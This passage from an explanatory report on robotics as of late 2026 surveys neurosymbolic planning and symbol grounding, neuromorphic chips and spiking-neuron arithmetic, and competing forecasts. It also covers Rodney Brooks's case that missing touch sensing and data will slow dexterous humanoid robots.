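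A third design puts the symbols inside the policy. *NS-VLA* adds the name of the current step to a VLA's instruction without otherwise changing the network's design. When one step ends, the network immediately predicts a new block of movements, so the robot never carries out movements meant for the previous step. The training software divides demonstrations into steps wherever the gripper opens or closes, so people don't have to do the labelling. This suits picking and placing, but probably not wiping or stirring, where the grip stays the same.

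Scheutz's group has also looked for symbols in a VLA that wasn't designed to use them. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined OpenVLA's hidden layers for signs of objects' properties, their relations and the state of the action. They wanted to connect the network to a symbolic program that could monitor it. If these states can be read reliably, robot makers could keep their learned policies and add the monitoring afterwards.

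### Where the symbols come from

All these designs depend on facts such as `(clear b5)`, but a camera supplies only pixels. Someone has to choose which facts matter, and the software has to decide from the images whether each one is true. The central difficulty for neurosymbolic robots is connecting each symbol to the thing it stands for, which researchers call the symbol-grounding problem.

Even ordinary phrases and objects can be hard to ground. In *Bounding Boxes as Goals* (Andreyev, Eum and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns "top shelf" into a range of heights in the camera's picture, which becomes wrong if the camera moves. TiPToP's default method encloses each object in a simple shape with no hollows. It therefore treats the space inside a banana's curve as part of the banana, and the robot handles bananas badly.

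A single photograph cannot establish some facts, such as whether a robot has checked an engine's oil, because the engine looks the same before and after. *PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) gives a vision-language model tools for measuring geometry and recalling earlier facts, and lets the model decide when to use them.

Researchers are also trying to get software to learn the predicates and operators from demonstrations. Lorang and colleagues treat each demonstration as an arrow between two unknown states of the world, with a photograph of each. The arrows form a map, and the software merges states that play the same role. A logic solver then looks for the simplest set of predicates and operators that would produce a map of the same shape, and writes the result in PDDL. As few as five demonstrations of a skill can be enough, but the method assumes the map is complete and free of errors.

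*Symskill* (2025) learns predicates for the relative positions of objects and the skills that change those positions. Lorang and colleagues argue that position alone misses changes that depend on time, such as food cooking. Their own method can include waiting as a transition between states.

Kamale and Berenson start from a single demonstration and have a vision-language model write both PDDL files. A program checks the files' grammar, then a planner tests whether they lead to a plan. An empty plan is a warning sign, because it means the goal was already true at the start. Next, the model compares the starting facts with the first image and the plan with the task description. The robot then carries out the plan, and any failure goes back to the model for correction. In simulation, this method did better than having a vision-language model plan directly.

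People still have work to do in each of these methods:

| Method | What the software works out | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Objects, starting facts and goal | All the operators and a worked example |
| Shen and colleagues | Objects, shapes, grips and goal | Predicates, operators and motion controllers |
| Lorang and colleagues | Predicates, operators and learned skills | Demonstrations, a name for each skill, and judgements about which photographs show the same state |
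| Kamale and Berenson | Predicates, operators, starting facts and goal | One demonstration with the objects' positions, a task description and a list of action names |

The human work has shifted from writing logic to labelling and describing, which takes less expertise but still has to be done. Exact object positions are also much easier to get in a simulator than in a kitchen. Learning can also reduce the readability that makes symbols attractive. Kamale and Berenson warn that learned predicates can be hard to inspect, so when a plan fails, an engineer may not know whether the fault lies in the predicate, its link to the images or the order of actions.

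### A forecast for hybrid software

Scheutz and Marcus argue for what robots need but don't say when robots will have it. *Robotics and Embodied Intelligence*, from the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation that surveys researchers about future science, expects hybrid systems to become widespread within 5 years and robots to become more adaptable within 10. At 25 years, it expects learning through development and throughout a robot's life to remain central. The text discusses the RoboCup 2026 robot football tournament, so these forecasts are for around 2031, 2036 and 2051. The 5-year and 10-year entries describe robots' abilities in almost identical words, so it will be hard to tell whether the second forecast has come true.

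GESDA's reason is that robot data is scarce, which favours building in what engineers already know over making a network learn everything from experience. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Ambi Robotics, makes a similar argument in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025). According to The Robot Report, he expects the data gap to stop robots from gaining real-world skills as quickly as chatbots gained fluency.

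But "hybrid" covers far more than neurosymbolic software. GESDA includes physics models, feedback control and standard methods for mapping a room. A VLA running above an ordinary balance controller would probably count, so the 5-year forecast could come true without any symbolic planners. GESDA also expects working robots to produce so much data that the shortage ends within 25 years, and scarce data would then no longer be a reason to build in knowledge.

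## The case that robots need brain-like hardware

A symbolic planner changes a robot's software and can run on any chip, but advocates of neuromorphic hardware think conventional chips are part of the problem. The engineer Carver Mead introduced brain-like analogue circuits in 1986. Many researchers who followed him see robots as a natural use for such hardware because a robot has to react quickly on a small battery.

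The fullest statement of their case comes from the August 2025 workshop, which the US National Science Foundation convened for about seventy researchers and programme managers. Fellous and colleagues published the long report in January 2026, and a shorter, more combative paper followed in April, with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador as first author. Fellous and colleagues describe three gaps that they think larger models are unlikely to close: AI can't act in the physical world, it doesn't learn after deployment, and it wastes energy and data. As an example of the first gap, they write that AI "cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes". Figure's dishwasher demonstration has weakened that example, but they also mention making an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, which is harder.

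The argument for new hardware starts from the third gap. In an ordinary computer, moving numbers between memory and processor takes far more energy than doing the arithmetic. Large networks make this worse by using billions of parameters at every step, whatever the input. In a brain, the synapses (the connections between neurons) both store information and compute with it. Only about 0.1% of neurons are active at any moment, and the whole brain uses roughly 20 watts.

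One comparison in the April paper is weaker than it looks. It sets the brain's 20 watts against the roughly 50 gigawatt-hours needed to train a leading language model, enough to run a brain for about 285,000 years. But developers train a model once and copy it to every robot, so none of that energy comes from a robot's battery. The 20-watt figure also excludes the energy used in what the paper describes as evolution's "uncountable" training trials.

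The argument is stronger for a robot that is already running. In people, a reflex steadies the gaze about 10 milliseconds after the head moves, too fast for the cortex to take part. New glasses disrupt this reflex. The cerebellum recalibrates it over hours or days, and a faster circuit adopts the new setting. Fellous and colleagues want robots to combine slow learning and fast reaction in the same way, with much of the computing done close to the sensors and motors.

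Alois Knoll of the Technical University of Munich has made the energy argument on a larger scale. *WRC2026*, a Chinese report from August's World Robot Conference (魏, 2026), quotes him asking whether today's kind of computing could power one to ten billion humanoids that depend heavily on AI. The answer depends on how many robots there are. If each robot's computer drew 100 watts around the clock, a billion robots would need 100 gigawatts, about 3% of the world's average electricity use. Ten billion would need nearly 30%.

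### From incoming pulses to a spike

The simplest widely used model of a spiking neuron is called leaky integrate-and-fire. It has one changing quantity, a voltage *V*, which rises when pulses arrive and drains away between them:

*T* d*V*/d*t* = −*V* + *RI*

*V* is the voltage above its resting level, *I* is the current from incoming pulses, and *R* sets how far that current raises the voltage. The larger *T* is, the more slowly the voltage leaks away. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out its own pulse, called a spike, and *V* drops back to zero.

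Digital chips usually work in small time steps, which turns the equation into a simple update:

*V*(now) = *a* × *V*(one step ago) + *w* × *S*

Here *a* is the fraction of the voltage that survives each step, *w* is the weight of the connection, and *S* is 1 if a pulse has arrived and 0 if not. A neuron with many inputs adds up a *w* × *S* term for each. With *a* = 0.8, *w* = 0.5 and a threshold of 1, four steps might go like this:

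| Step | Pulse? | Left from the step before | New voltage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 0.50 | No spike |
| 2 | No | 0.40 | 0.40 | No spike |
| 3 | Yes | 0.32 | 0.82 | No spike |
| 4 | Yes | 0.66 | 1.16 | Spike, then back to 0 |

The timing of the pulses matters as well as their number. If a pulse arrived only every fourth step, the voltage would never exceed 0.85 and the neuron would never fire, however long the pulses continued. A unit in an ordinary feedforward network has no memory of earlier inputs, so its output depends only on its present ones.

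### Why energy follows activity

Suppose each neuron in a layer of 1,000 connects to all 1,000 neurons in the next layer, making a million connections. An ordinary chip running a dense network does a multiplication and an addition for every connection at every step. If 20 neurons in the first layer spike, a neuromorphic chip has to process only their 20,000 connections. A simple spike always counts as 1, so the chip can add the weights without multiplying.

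Engineers call each of these small jobs a synaptic operation and compare chips by how many they can do per second. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) gives a peak of 37.5 billion for Intel's first Loihi chip. As a rough guide, the energy a chip uses over a time *t* is

*E* = *P*₀*t* + *nce*

where *P*₀ is the power it draws when idle, *n* is the number of spikes, *c* is the number of connections each spike reaches and *e* is the energy per synaptic operation. The saving depends on keeping *n* low. If half the neurons in the example spiked at every step, the chip would have 500,000 operations to do and would also have to deliver 500 separate messages. Idle power sets a floor that no amount of inactivity can lower, so only measurements on working robots can settle how much a neuromorphic chip saves.

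Event cameras apply the same principle to vision. Each pixel sends an event when its brightness has changed by a set proportion since its last event. The event contains the pixel's row and column, the time, and whether the brightness went up or down.

When a dark mug slides to the right across a white table, a fixed ordinary camera of 640 by 480 pixels sends 307,200 pixel values in every frame, nearly all of them the same as in the frame before. An event camera with the same resolution sends "darker" events from the pixels along the mug's front edge and "brighter" events from those along its back edge. The table and the plain middle of the mug produce no events. If the mug is 100 pixels tall and moves by one pixel, about 200 pixels change. If the table is four times as bright as the mug and a pixel sends an event for each brightness change of about 22%, each of those pixels sends six events,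 for a total of about 1,200.

A walking robot would save less, because its moving camera makes every edge in view produce events. A still scene produces too few events, so Eames and colleagues had to shake their camera. Fellous and colleagues therefore want engineers to combine events with the steady information in ordinary frames, as the retina and early visual cortex do.

### Loihi 2, SpiNNaker2 and Hala Point

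Intel introduced Loihi 2, its second research chip, in 2021. It has 128 cores, each holding up to 8,192 neurons, or about a million in all. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) gives its capacity as up to 120 million connections. When a message reaches a core, one block of circuits applies the connection weights and adds up the results, then a second block updates the neurons and sends out any new spikes. The weights and voltages stay inside the core.

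*Evolutionary Mapping of Neural Networks to Spatial Accelerators* (2026) explains that spikes take longer and use more energy the farther they travel across the chip, so it matters which neurons are placed on which cores. The paper uses an automated search to choose the placement, testing layouts on the real hardware.

Loihi 2 can also send graded spikes, which carry a number rather than just a pulse, and some of its uses barely involve spikes. *Robust PnP on a Neuromorphic Processor for Object Pose Estimation* (2026) uses the chip to estimate an object's position and orientation from a camera image, which most robot arms need to do. The method doesn't pass messages as asynchronous spikes, yet the paper reports that it benefits from the chip's energy efficiency. Robots may therefore gain from chips that place memory beside computation, even if spikes turn out to matter little.

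SpiNNaker2, which grew out of a University of Manchester project, takes a more flexible approach by simulating neurons in software. Each chip runs this software on 152 small Arm processor cores, related to those in phones. *The Potential Impact of Neuromorphic Computing on Radio Telescope Observatories* (2026) describes boards with 48 of these chips each.

Hala Point is a computer with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven. Intel says it supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and draws at most 2,600 watts. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, so at full power Hala Point uses roughly 10,000 times as much power per neuron as a brain, and its neurons are far simpler.

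Intel has not publicly replaced Loihi 2. Its overview page, *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities*, listed no third generation in July 2026, and an October paper, *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), still calls Loihi 2 Intel's recent processor. Darwin Monkey, a Chinese machine that simulates billions of neurons, is larger than Intel's Hala Point, according to Pereira (2025) in *China Builds World’s Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer*.

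SpiNNaker2's maker, SpiNNcloud, renamed itself Sparxity in October 2026. *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026) describes the company's new installation of 656,640 cores (4,320 chips) at a German supercomputing centre and its expansion into running trained AI models. Its planned next chip, SpiNNext, is aimed at the same market. According to CORDIS's *Human brain-like computing for generative AI*, a European Union project description, the chip will have built-in support for the selective computation used in modern generative AI. If neuromorphic chips reach robots in large numbers, they may come from designs for data centres, much as today's robot computers came from graphics cards.

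The clearest use of a neuromorphic chip in a robot so far is in a fingertip built by Analog Devices, which the chip company Innatera described in October 2026. The fingertip contains Innatera's Pulsar chip, which measures 2.8 by 2.6 millimetres. Nexithon Technologies' *Innatera Put a 200-Neuron Brain in a Robot Finger* (2026) reports that a network of about 200 spiking neurons told paper, plastic, foam and wood apart with 98% accuracy as the finger moved across them, and calls this one of the first production examples of neuromorphic hardware in a robot. Sorting four materials is a modest task, but it suits the hardware because touch signals are brief and a slipping object needs a fast response.

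### Why training has lagged

Developers train ordinary networks by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts the weight to reduce it. This method fails with spikes. In the four-step example above, suppose the neuron should have spiked at step 3, where the voltage reached only 0.82. Raising the weight from 0.50 to 0.51 lifts the voltage to 0.84, which still produces no spike, so the error stays the same. Backpropagation therefore leaves the weight unchanged, even though raising it to 0.61 would have produced the spike.

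Researchers have several ways around this. The simplest is to train an ordinary network and then convert it, as Stewart and colleagues did for their space station robot. A converted network often represents a number by how often a neuron fires. In 10 steps a neuron can fire at most 10 times, so 0.73 is rounded to 0.7. Getting the second decimal place right takes 100 steps, which at a millisecond each is too slow for a robot to keep its balance. Graded spikes avoid this delay by sending the number in a single message.

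Another method, the surrogate gradient, trains the spiking network directly. The neuron fires or stays inactive as usual, but when the software computes the corrections, it replaces the sudden jump at the threshold with a smooth slope. A voltage of 0.82 then counts as nearly a spike, and the weight goes up. This works, but the correction is approximate, and the software normally has to store the state of every neuron at every time step and work backwards through those states. Developers mostly run this training on graphics cards, which Fellous and colleagues describe as poorly matched to sparse, irregular work. Training a spiking network can therefore take a lot of computing resources even if running it takes few.

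The chip can also learn by itself. Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* contrasts ordinary training, done in advance on labelled data, with learning while the chip runs, using rules based on when neurons fire. A typical rule strengthens a connection if its input spike arrives just before the neuron fires. The rule uses only information already at the connection, so a robot could keep learning as it worked, which would address the second of the workshop's gaps. But the rule doesn't depend on whether the robot picked up the bowl, so researchers have to add a signal for success, and it is hard to work out which of millions of connections contributed to it.

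GESDA's *Unconventional Computing*, a chapter of the Swiss foundation's science forecasts, says neuromorphic computing performs significantly worse than deep learning because of this lack of efficient training methods. It also notes recent progress, including work that runs backpropagation on neuromorphic chips.

### Weaknesses the field admits

The January report frankly lists the field's weaknesses, and GESDA adds to the list. One weakness is software. GESDA finds that the lack of shared frameworks keeps research fragmented and makes neuromorphic models far more complicated to build than conventional ones. Intel was already trying to address this when it launched Loihi 2 and released Lava, a free software framework, to meet the "need for software convergence". Fellous and colleagues want something like URDF, the common file format that lets roboticists share descriptions of a robot's body.

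Memory may be a harder problem. Neuromorphic chips mostly rely on SRAM, a fast memory that fits beside the computing circuits but costs more than 20 times as much per bit as DRAM, the main memory in ordinary computers. If each connection stores one parameter, the three-billion-parameter vision-language model inside π0 would need 25 Loihi 2 chips. The largest model that Yu and colleagues attached to a robot, with 552 billion parameters, would need 4,600, about four times as many as Hala Point contains.

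Real networks can also take up more room than these figures imply. Researchers have put the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain, about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, onto Loihi 2. It took 12 chips, although one chip's stated capacity is more than enough. Fellous and colleagues blame each core's small memory and call linking so many cores tedious.

They want academic designers to have access to DRAM, but DRAM works best when a chip reads it in a predictable order, and spikes arrive unpredictably. The January report accepts that regular, layer-by-layer updates, which ordinary chips already use, may therefore continue to offer the best balance of cost, speed and efficiency. A neuromorphic chip large enough to run a VLA might have to give up some of the event-driven operation that makes it neuromorphic.

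The field also has few theorems about what its networks can do and few guarantees about how they will behave. A more basic problem, according to an older version of GESDA's text, is that researchers still don't know which parts of the brain they need to copy, or in how much detail. This makes a disappointing result hard to interpret, because the idea might be wrong or the copy might have left out something essential.

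### Two timelines that don't fit together

The workshop and GESDA (2025) both give dated forecasts. GESDA released its on 15 October 2025, within two months of the workshop, so the two sets can be compared on the same timeline.

| Date | Fellous and colleagues | GESDA |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years (by about 2030) | Event-based sensing for low-power robot perception in real time | Neuromorphic navigation and motor control in small robots, for research only |
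| 5 to 10 years (about 2030 to 2035) | A standard layered operating system for robots; fleet learning, in which many robots share experience | At 10 years, the dominant computing framework for embodied AI that handles sensing and movement |
| 10 to 20 years (about 2035 to 2045) | Robots with adaptive autonomy in unstructured human surroundings | No entry |
| 20 years or more (2045 onwards) | Neuromorphic chips in mass production | At 25 years, neuromorphic robots in wide use in defence and care |

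The workshop's two papers also differ from each other on timing. The table follows the April paper except for mass production, where the 20-year figure comes from the January paper. The April paper lists chips "manufactured at production scale" as a long-term goal, and elsewhere defines the long term as 10 to 20 years. Fleet learning moved later, from the 5-year list in January to the 5-to-10-year list in April.

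The forecasts disagree most about the chips. GESDA expects neuromorphic computing to dominate embodied AI by about 2035, ten years before the January report's date for the start of mass production. Both could be right if robots stay rare. *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company has built 70,000 chips, while The Economist's figures imply that China made fewer than 20,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. At one chip per robot, a modest production run could supply a market of that size, but not the million robots a year that Tesla is planning for.

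GESDA also expects hardware with new kinds of memory, better suited to spiking networks, to reach commercial scale within five years. It expects this because of demand for energy-efficient deep learning, so the hardware might count as neuromorphic or just as a better AI chip. A definition of "neuromorphic" loose enough to include it would make the 2035 forecast much easier to meet.

Even so, GESDA's sequence is hard to believe. At five years, it expects neuromorphic robots to be confined to research because they still perform worse than deep learning. At ten years, it expects them to be the dominant design, yet it doesn't expect wide use in defence and care until about 2050. Most technologies have customers before they dominate a field. A performance gap can close in five years, but GESDA expects better neuron models and learning rules to close this one, which assumes that the problems that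 have held the field back will be solved.

Both forecasts come largely from people with a stake in the field. Johannes Schemmel, one of the four chairs of GESDA's committee on the subject, runs a laboratory at Heidelberg University that develops neuromorphic hardware. The workshop's entries are research goals, and the April paper includes a request for the money and training to meet them.

The workshop's view of robot hardware is the more cautious of the two. Its goal of robots with adaptive autonomy doesn't specify a neuromorphic chip. For the next few years, Fellous and colleagues recommend opening the neural processing units in smartphones to robot builders, so they don't have to wait for neuromorphic chips. Competition has already made these units cheap and efficient.

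## The case that hands, bodies and data will keep robots slow to arrive

Rodney Brooks, whose companies have sold robot vacuum cleaners, factory robots and warehouse carts, expects robots in general to do well but today's humanoids to fail. He explained why in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025. He criticizes robots that learn from video, but his objection about hands would also apply to robots with symbolic planners or neuromorphic chips, because their hands would also have very little sense of touch.

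Brooks has a stake in the question because his current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled robots for warehouses. He says investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will soon take over.

### Why hands need touch

Brooks notes that humanoid makers promise a machine that can take over manual work without anyone rearranging the workplace. To do that, a robot needs roughly human dexterity, meaning the ability to handle varied objects with fine control of position and force. After more than 60 years of research, the most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

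His second premise is that human handling depends on touch. Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took her seven seconds. When her fingertips were anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel forces in the rest of her hand. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to gentle pressure and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons add information about stretch and force.

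Readers of the essay raised two good objections. One pointed to a woman who has never had a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag's inner pocket, tell the objects apart and pull out the right one. Another reader argued that a person who suddenly loses touch is a poor guide to a machine that learned without it, since the machine might use other sensors. Brooks accepts that possibility and rules out only ordinary colour cameras on their own.

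### What the training data leave out

When Brooks wrote, Figure and Tesla had chosen ordinary cameras. Figure planned to train its humanoids on first-person video of people, and Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Here’s A $32 Million Bet That Robots Don’t Need A Billion Dollars* that a year later Figure committed a billion dollars to collecting real-world data, including 16 million videos.

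Remote-controlled demonstrations also record the robot's joint positions, but they capture little information about touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimates that they are accurate to within 1 to 3 centimetres. The operators can't feel forces at the robot's wrists, and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. Folding towels still works well because a pinch is enough and the camera shows whether the cloth has moved.

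Errors of a centimetre matter much more when a robot presses on something hard. Roboticists have had a solution for over 40 years, which Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) illustrates with a robot writing on a whiteboard. Engineers program the arm to act as if a spring were pulling the pen towards its target:

force = stiffness × distance from the target

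Suppose the software misjudges the board's position and aims the pen 1 centimetre behind the surface. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the pen presses with 20 newtons, about the weight of a 2-kilogram bag of flour, which may crush its tip. At 100 newtons per metre, it presses with 1 newton and writes normally. The engineer therefore makes the spring soft towards the board and stiff along its surface. But someone has to know the robot, the task and the surroundings well enough to choose those stiffnesses, and turning a jar lid requires different values from writing on a whiteboard.

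Learned policies mostly predict positions rather than forces. Scott Kuindersma, who recently left the humanoid maker Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that video and human demonstrations lack many of the signals a robot needs to control force intelligently. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, agreed that even with an internet-sized collection of position data, more work would very likely remain. Her agreement matters because her laboratory introduced VLAs.

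Robot data are also scarce. According to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026), each hour of remote control ties up a robot and a person, and only a fraction of the recordings are useful. Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist, put the gap at 100,000 years of data. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of recordings, among the largest collections described so far, come to a little over 11 years.

Investors put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots in 2026 to narrow the gap (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*). That money can buy many more hours of video, but if Brooks is right, more video is the wrong way to narrow it.

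### Why touch has no equivalent of the telephone

Supporters of large models can answer that networks have surprised sceptics before, by learning speech, images and language from raw data. Brooks disputes that the data was raw, because people had already built structure into it or into the networks. Speech software usually cuts a recording into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and splits each into frequency bands, using methods that grew out of telephone engineering. Image software arranges pixels in a grid, and the networks that made the breakthrough detect the same patterns at every position, as cells in the visual cortex do. Language models receive text already divided into roughly 50,000 kinds of token.

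People have spent decades or centuries learning to send speech, pictures and writing over long distances, so they know which parts of each signal matter. Engineers have no established way to capture touch, store it and play it back to another person, so Brooks argues that they don't know what touch data a neural network should receive.

The history supports him less than he suggests. Many newer vision networks cut an image into patches and learn much of what engineers used to build in, so touch might not need decades of careful preparation either. But a network can't learn from a signal that nobody recorded. For example, an egg and a steel copy of it can look identical on video, even though the person picking them up feels the difference at once.

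Brooks also thinks robots are learning the wrong kind of thing, a policy that turns the latest sensor readings directly into a movement. People seem to follow a plan for their hands, and they use touch to adjust the plan or move to its next stage. The four-stage skills of Lorang and colleagues are similar, but their software works from positions rather than touch. If Brooks is right on this point, neurosymbolic designs have part of the answer, but they would still need touch to detect when a grasp is secure.

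### Other reasons to expect a long wait

Brooks mainly objects to the data companies have chosen, but Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics disputes that more training data is the answer at all. He doesn't reject learning, though. His company's *Agility and AI* describes engineers using virtual reality headsets to steer its Digit humanoid while the robot records force readings along with images and joint positions.

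Hurst puts more emphasis on the body. He told Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2026) that most robot arms are "very, very rigid", and he told Quanta Magazine that the right motor comes first, followed by millions of simulated attempts. He also said that, in many ways, engineers are getting robots to walk and run before they understand how walking works. He told the magazine that Digit could not reliably manage every staircase or doorway.

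In December 2026 Hurst said robots were 20 to 30 years away from doing household chores (Shao, 2026, *‘I do want a robot to lift my dad’*). That would be about 2046 to 2056, much later than his other estimate of ten years for useful work at home. The two estimates may refer to different amounts of housework, but the wide gap suggests neither is precise. His company sells robots to warehouses, and Hurst has argued that humanoids should start there, so a long wait for home robots wouldn't hurt his business.

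Yann LeCun blames missing software for the slow arrival of robots. As evidence, he points out that there are no domestic robots and that no machine can match a ten-year-old or even a house cat, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. He wants robots to have world models, which let an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", as Fortune (2026) quotes him. A robot with a world model could predict what several movements would do to a bowl, reject the ones that would tip it over, and choose from the rest.

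LeCun's view allows for more sudden progress than Brooks's, since good software can spread quickly to existing robots. He also has a financial stake in it through his company, AMI, which raised $1.03 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), and counts NVIDIA among its investors. Brooks finds the aim reasonable but complains that people use "world model" to mean different things. A world model trained only on video would also have the weakness he sees in policies, because it would have to predict the effects of forces that its training data didn't record.

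GESDA reports that major breakthroughs in robot hardware should take another 15 years, until about 2041. It says touch sensing is still too imprecise for soft and delicate objects, and that motors and computers drain batteries too fast. Yet in its 5-year forecast, titled "Robots become master manipulators", GESDA expects more dexterous robots to be commonplace in shops, warehouses, recycling and factories by about 2031. Both forecasts could come true if those jobs need only modest improvements in grippers. GESDA doesn't specify which breakthroughs will take 15 years, so the longer estimate is hard to test.

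### Brooks's predictions to 2036

Brooks published *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* in spring 2025, covering the period up to 1 January 2036. On humanoids he wrote, "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He added that walking humanoids would remain unsafe to be near unless someone invented new kinds of mechanical system. Agility has since unveiled a humanoid intended to work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

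"Pathetic" is too vague to measure, and Brooks allows for a good deal of progress. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he says that the dexterity of robots in use "may improve markedly" and still fall far short of human hands, so a robot could load dishwashers in thousands of homes without proving him wrong. His 2018 predictions are easier to check. He expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. For a robot that can get around almost any American home, including steps and clutter, his earliest dates were 2026 for a laboratory demonstration, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one.

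Brooks's prediction about neural computation is relevant to neuromorphic chips. Today's networks consist of simple units that add up weighted inputs, an idea that dates from between 1943 and 1960. Brooks expects researchers to try many replacements because current networks cost so much to train and need too much memory for cheap robots. He predicts several candidates but no clear winner by 2036, and says displacing the current approach will take much longer.

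GESDA's other forecast, that neuromorphic computing will be the dominant framework for embodied AI by about 2035, is unlikely to be right if Brooks is. Spiking networks would be one of his candidates, but no candidate would have won out yet, so a chip designer who builds one neuron model into silicon before 2036 would risk choosing the wrong one. SpiNNaker2 carries less of this risk because it simulates neurons in software. However, Brooks is writing about neuron models and learning methods, and doesn't mention neuromorphic chips. A chip that saves energy by keeping memory beside computation could succeed with ordinary networks without contradicting his prediction.

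### What the replies can and cannot answer

New hardware challenges the premise that nobody can record touch. Brooks himself describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which won a workshop prize in 2025. The operator wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from their own hand. The robot hand copies the operator's finger movements and records contact through sensors in its fingers and palm. The operator feels some of the force at their finger joints. GESDA lists dense tactile skins and better fingertip sensors on the newest research robots, and Innatera's fingertip can distinguish four materials.

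Robots can record touch with these devices, but the amount of touch data they provide is still far smaller than the amount of video available. Recordings from different touch sensors will also be hard to combine. Most cameras produce similar images, but one touch sensor may measure pressure, another vibration and a third the bending of a soft surface.

Newer electric motors offer a cheaper partial solution. They convert current into force so predictably that the motor can also serve as a force sensor, so any robot with such motors can collect force data as it works. Brooks thinks some of the sensing still has to be in the skin. A motor can measure how hard a finger is pushing, but it may not detect that a glass has just begun to slide.

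Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, denies that hardware is the main obstacle. "If you're blaming [it], you're making excuses," he told Quanta Magazine. His evidence is that today's robots become very capable when a person steers them. This is a strong reply to the view that robots need better hands before they can do anything useful. It is a weaker reply to Brooks, because human operators still have trouble with tasks that depend on touch.

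Robots can also avoid some of the need for touch by moving slowly. Yu and colleagues' robot could usually plug in a charger using only cameras, but it took nearly two minutes to do what most people do in seconds. Agrawal compares the method to nudging a chair with a car, where a driver going slowly can control where the chair goes without thinking about force. A slow robot may be fine for tidying up overnight, but it would struggle to catch a falling glass or keep up with a production line.

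Other replies question whether useful robots need human dexterity. Kuindersma calls it an overstatement that every useful handling task requires force control, although he thinks general-purpose humanoids do need it. The Bloomberg columnist Thomas Black (2026) reports in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* that Agility has contracts worth $300 million to supply 1,000 Digit robots for three years each. The robots are due to reach customers in the first half of 2027. The easiest jobs to automate include feeding materials into machines and putting items in bins.

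These contracts will test one of Brooks's firmest claims. In September 2025 he said that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Agility will earn $300,000 from each Digit over its contract, and the materials for the previous model cost $125,000. That leaves room for a profit, but Agility also has to pay for assembly, support and development, and it is still losing money. Even if Digit becomes profitable, that would be little evidence of when robots will do housework.

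A robot doesn't need a human shape either. Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin told AIhub (2026) that humanoids are rarely the right choice for an application today, and that a wheeled robot with a stable base is better at picking up and moving a block. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol suggested that several specialised robots could together match a person's range of abilities. Waymo's driverless taxis, which have no hands, already carry paying passengers.

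Brooks agrees with much of this. He says suction grippers have improved a lot because a soft cup adapts to whatever it touches, so the robot needs less skill and may be able to learn from video alone. He expects large markets for machines that handle only fruit, clothing or small parts, and for a machine that helps carers lift frail people out of bed. He also expects "humanoid" to become a looser term, covering robots with wheels, three arms or suction cups, so by 2040 there may be many robots called humanoids but few that can light a match.

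## What learned robots can do at the end of 2026

Brooks and the supporters of large learned models disagree about whether a policy trained on recordings can cope with the ordinary world. Researchers can settle part of that disagreement by putting a robot in a room it has never worked in, or giving it a chore that wasn't in its training, and counting how often it succeeds. So far, the companies that build the policies have done much of the counting. They choose the tasks and write the scoring rules, so it helps to check what a robot had to do to get its success rate.

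Sales, a second source of evidence, are growing fast, but a shipped humanoid may be used to dance at a shopping centre or record training data.

### One model for many chores

Physical Intelligence, the start-up behind π0, released π0.7 in April 2026. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA with about five billion parameters that runs on several kinds of robots with one or two arms. All of them have parallel two-finger grippers, the old design Brooks complains about, so the results don't depend on better hands.

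The main novelty is the notes attached to the training data, which give each recording's length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and a flag for any stretch where the robot made a mistake. The network can then learn from clumsy and failed attempts without copying them, because developers prompt it for quality 5, no mistakes and a brisk pace when the robot is working. A separate image-generating model can add to the prompt a picture of what the cameras should show a few seconds later, such as a gripper closed around a fridge handle.

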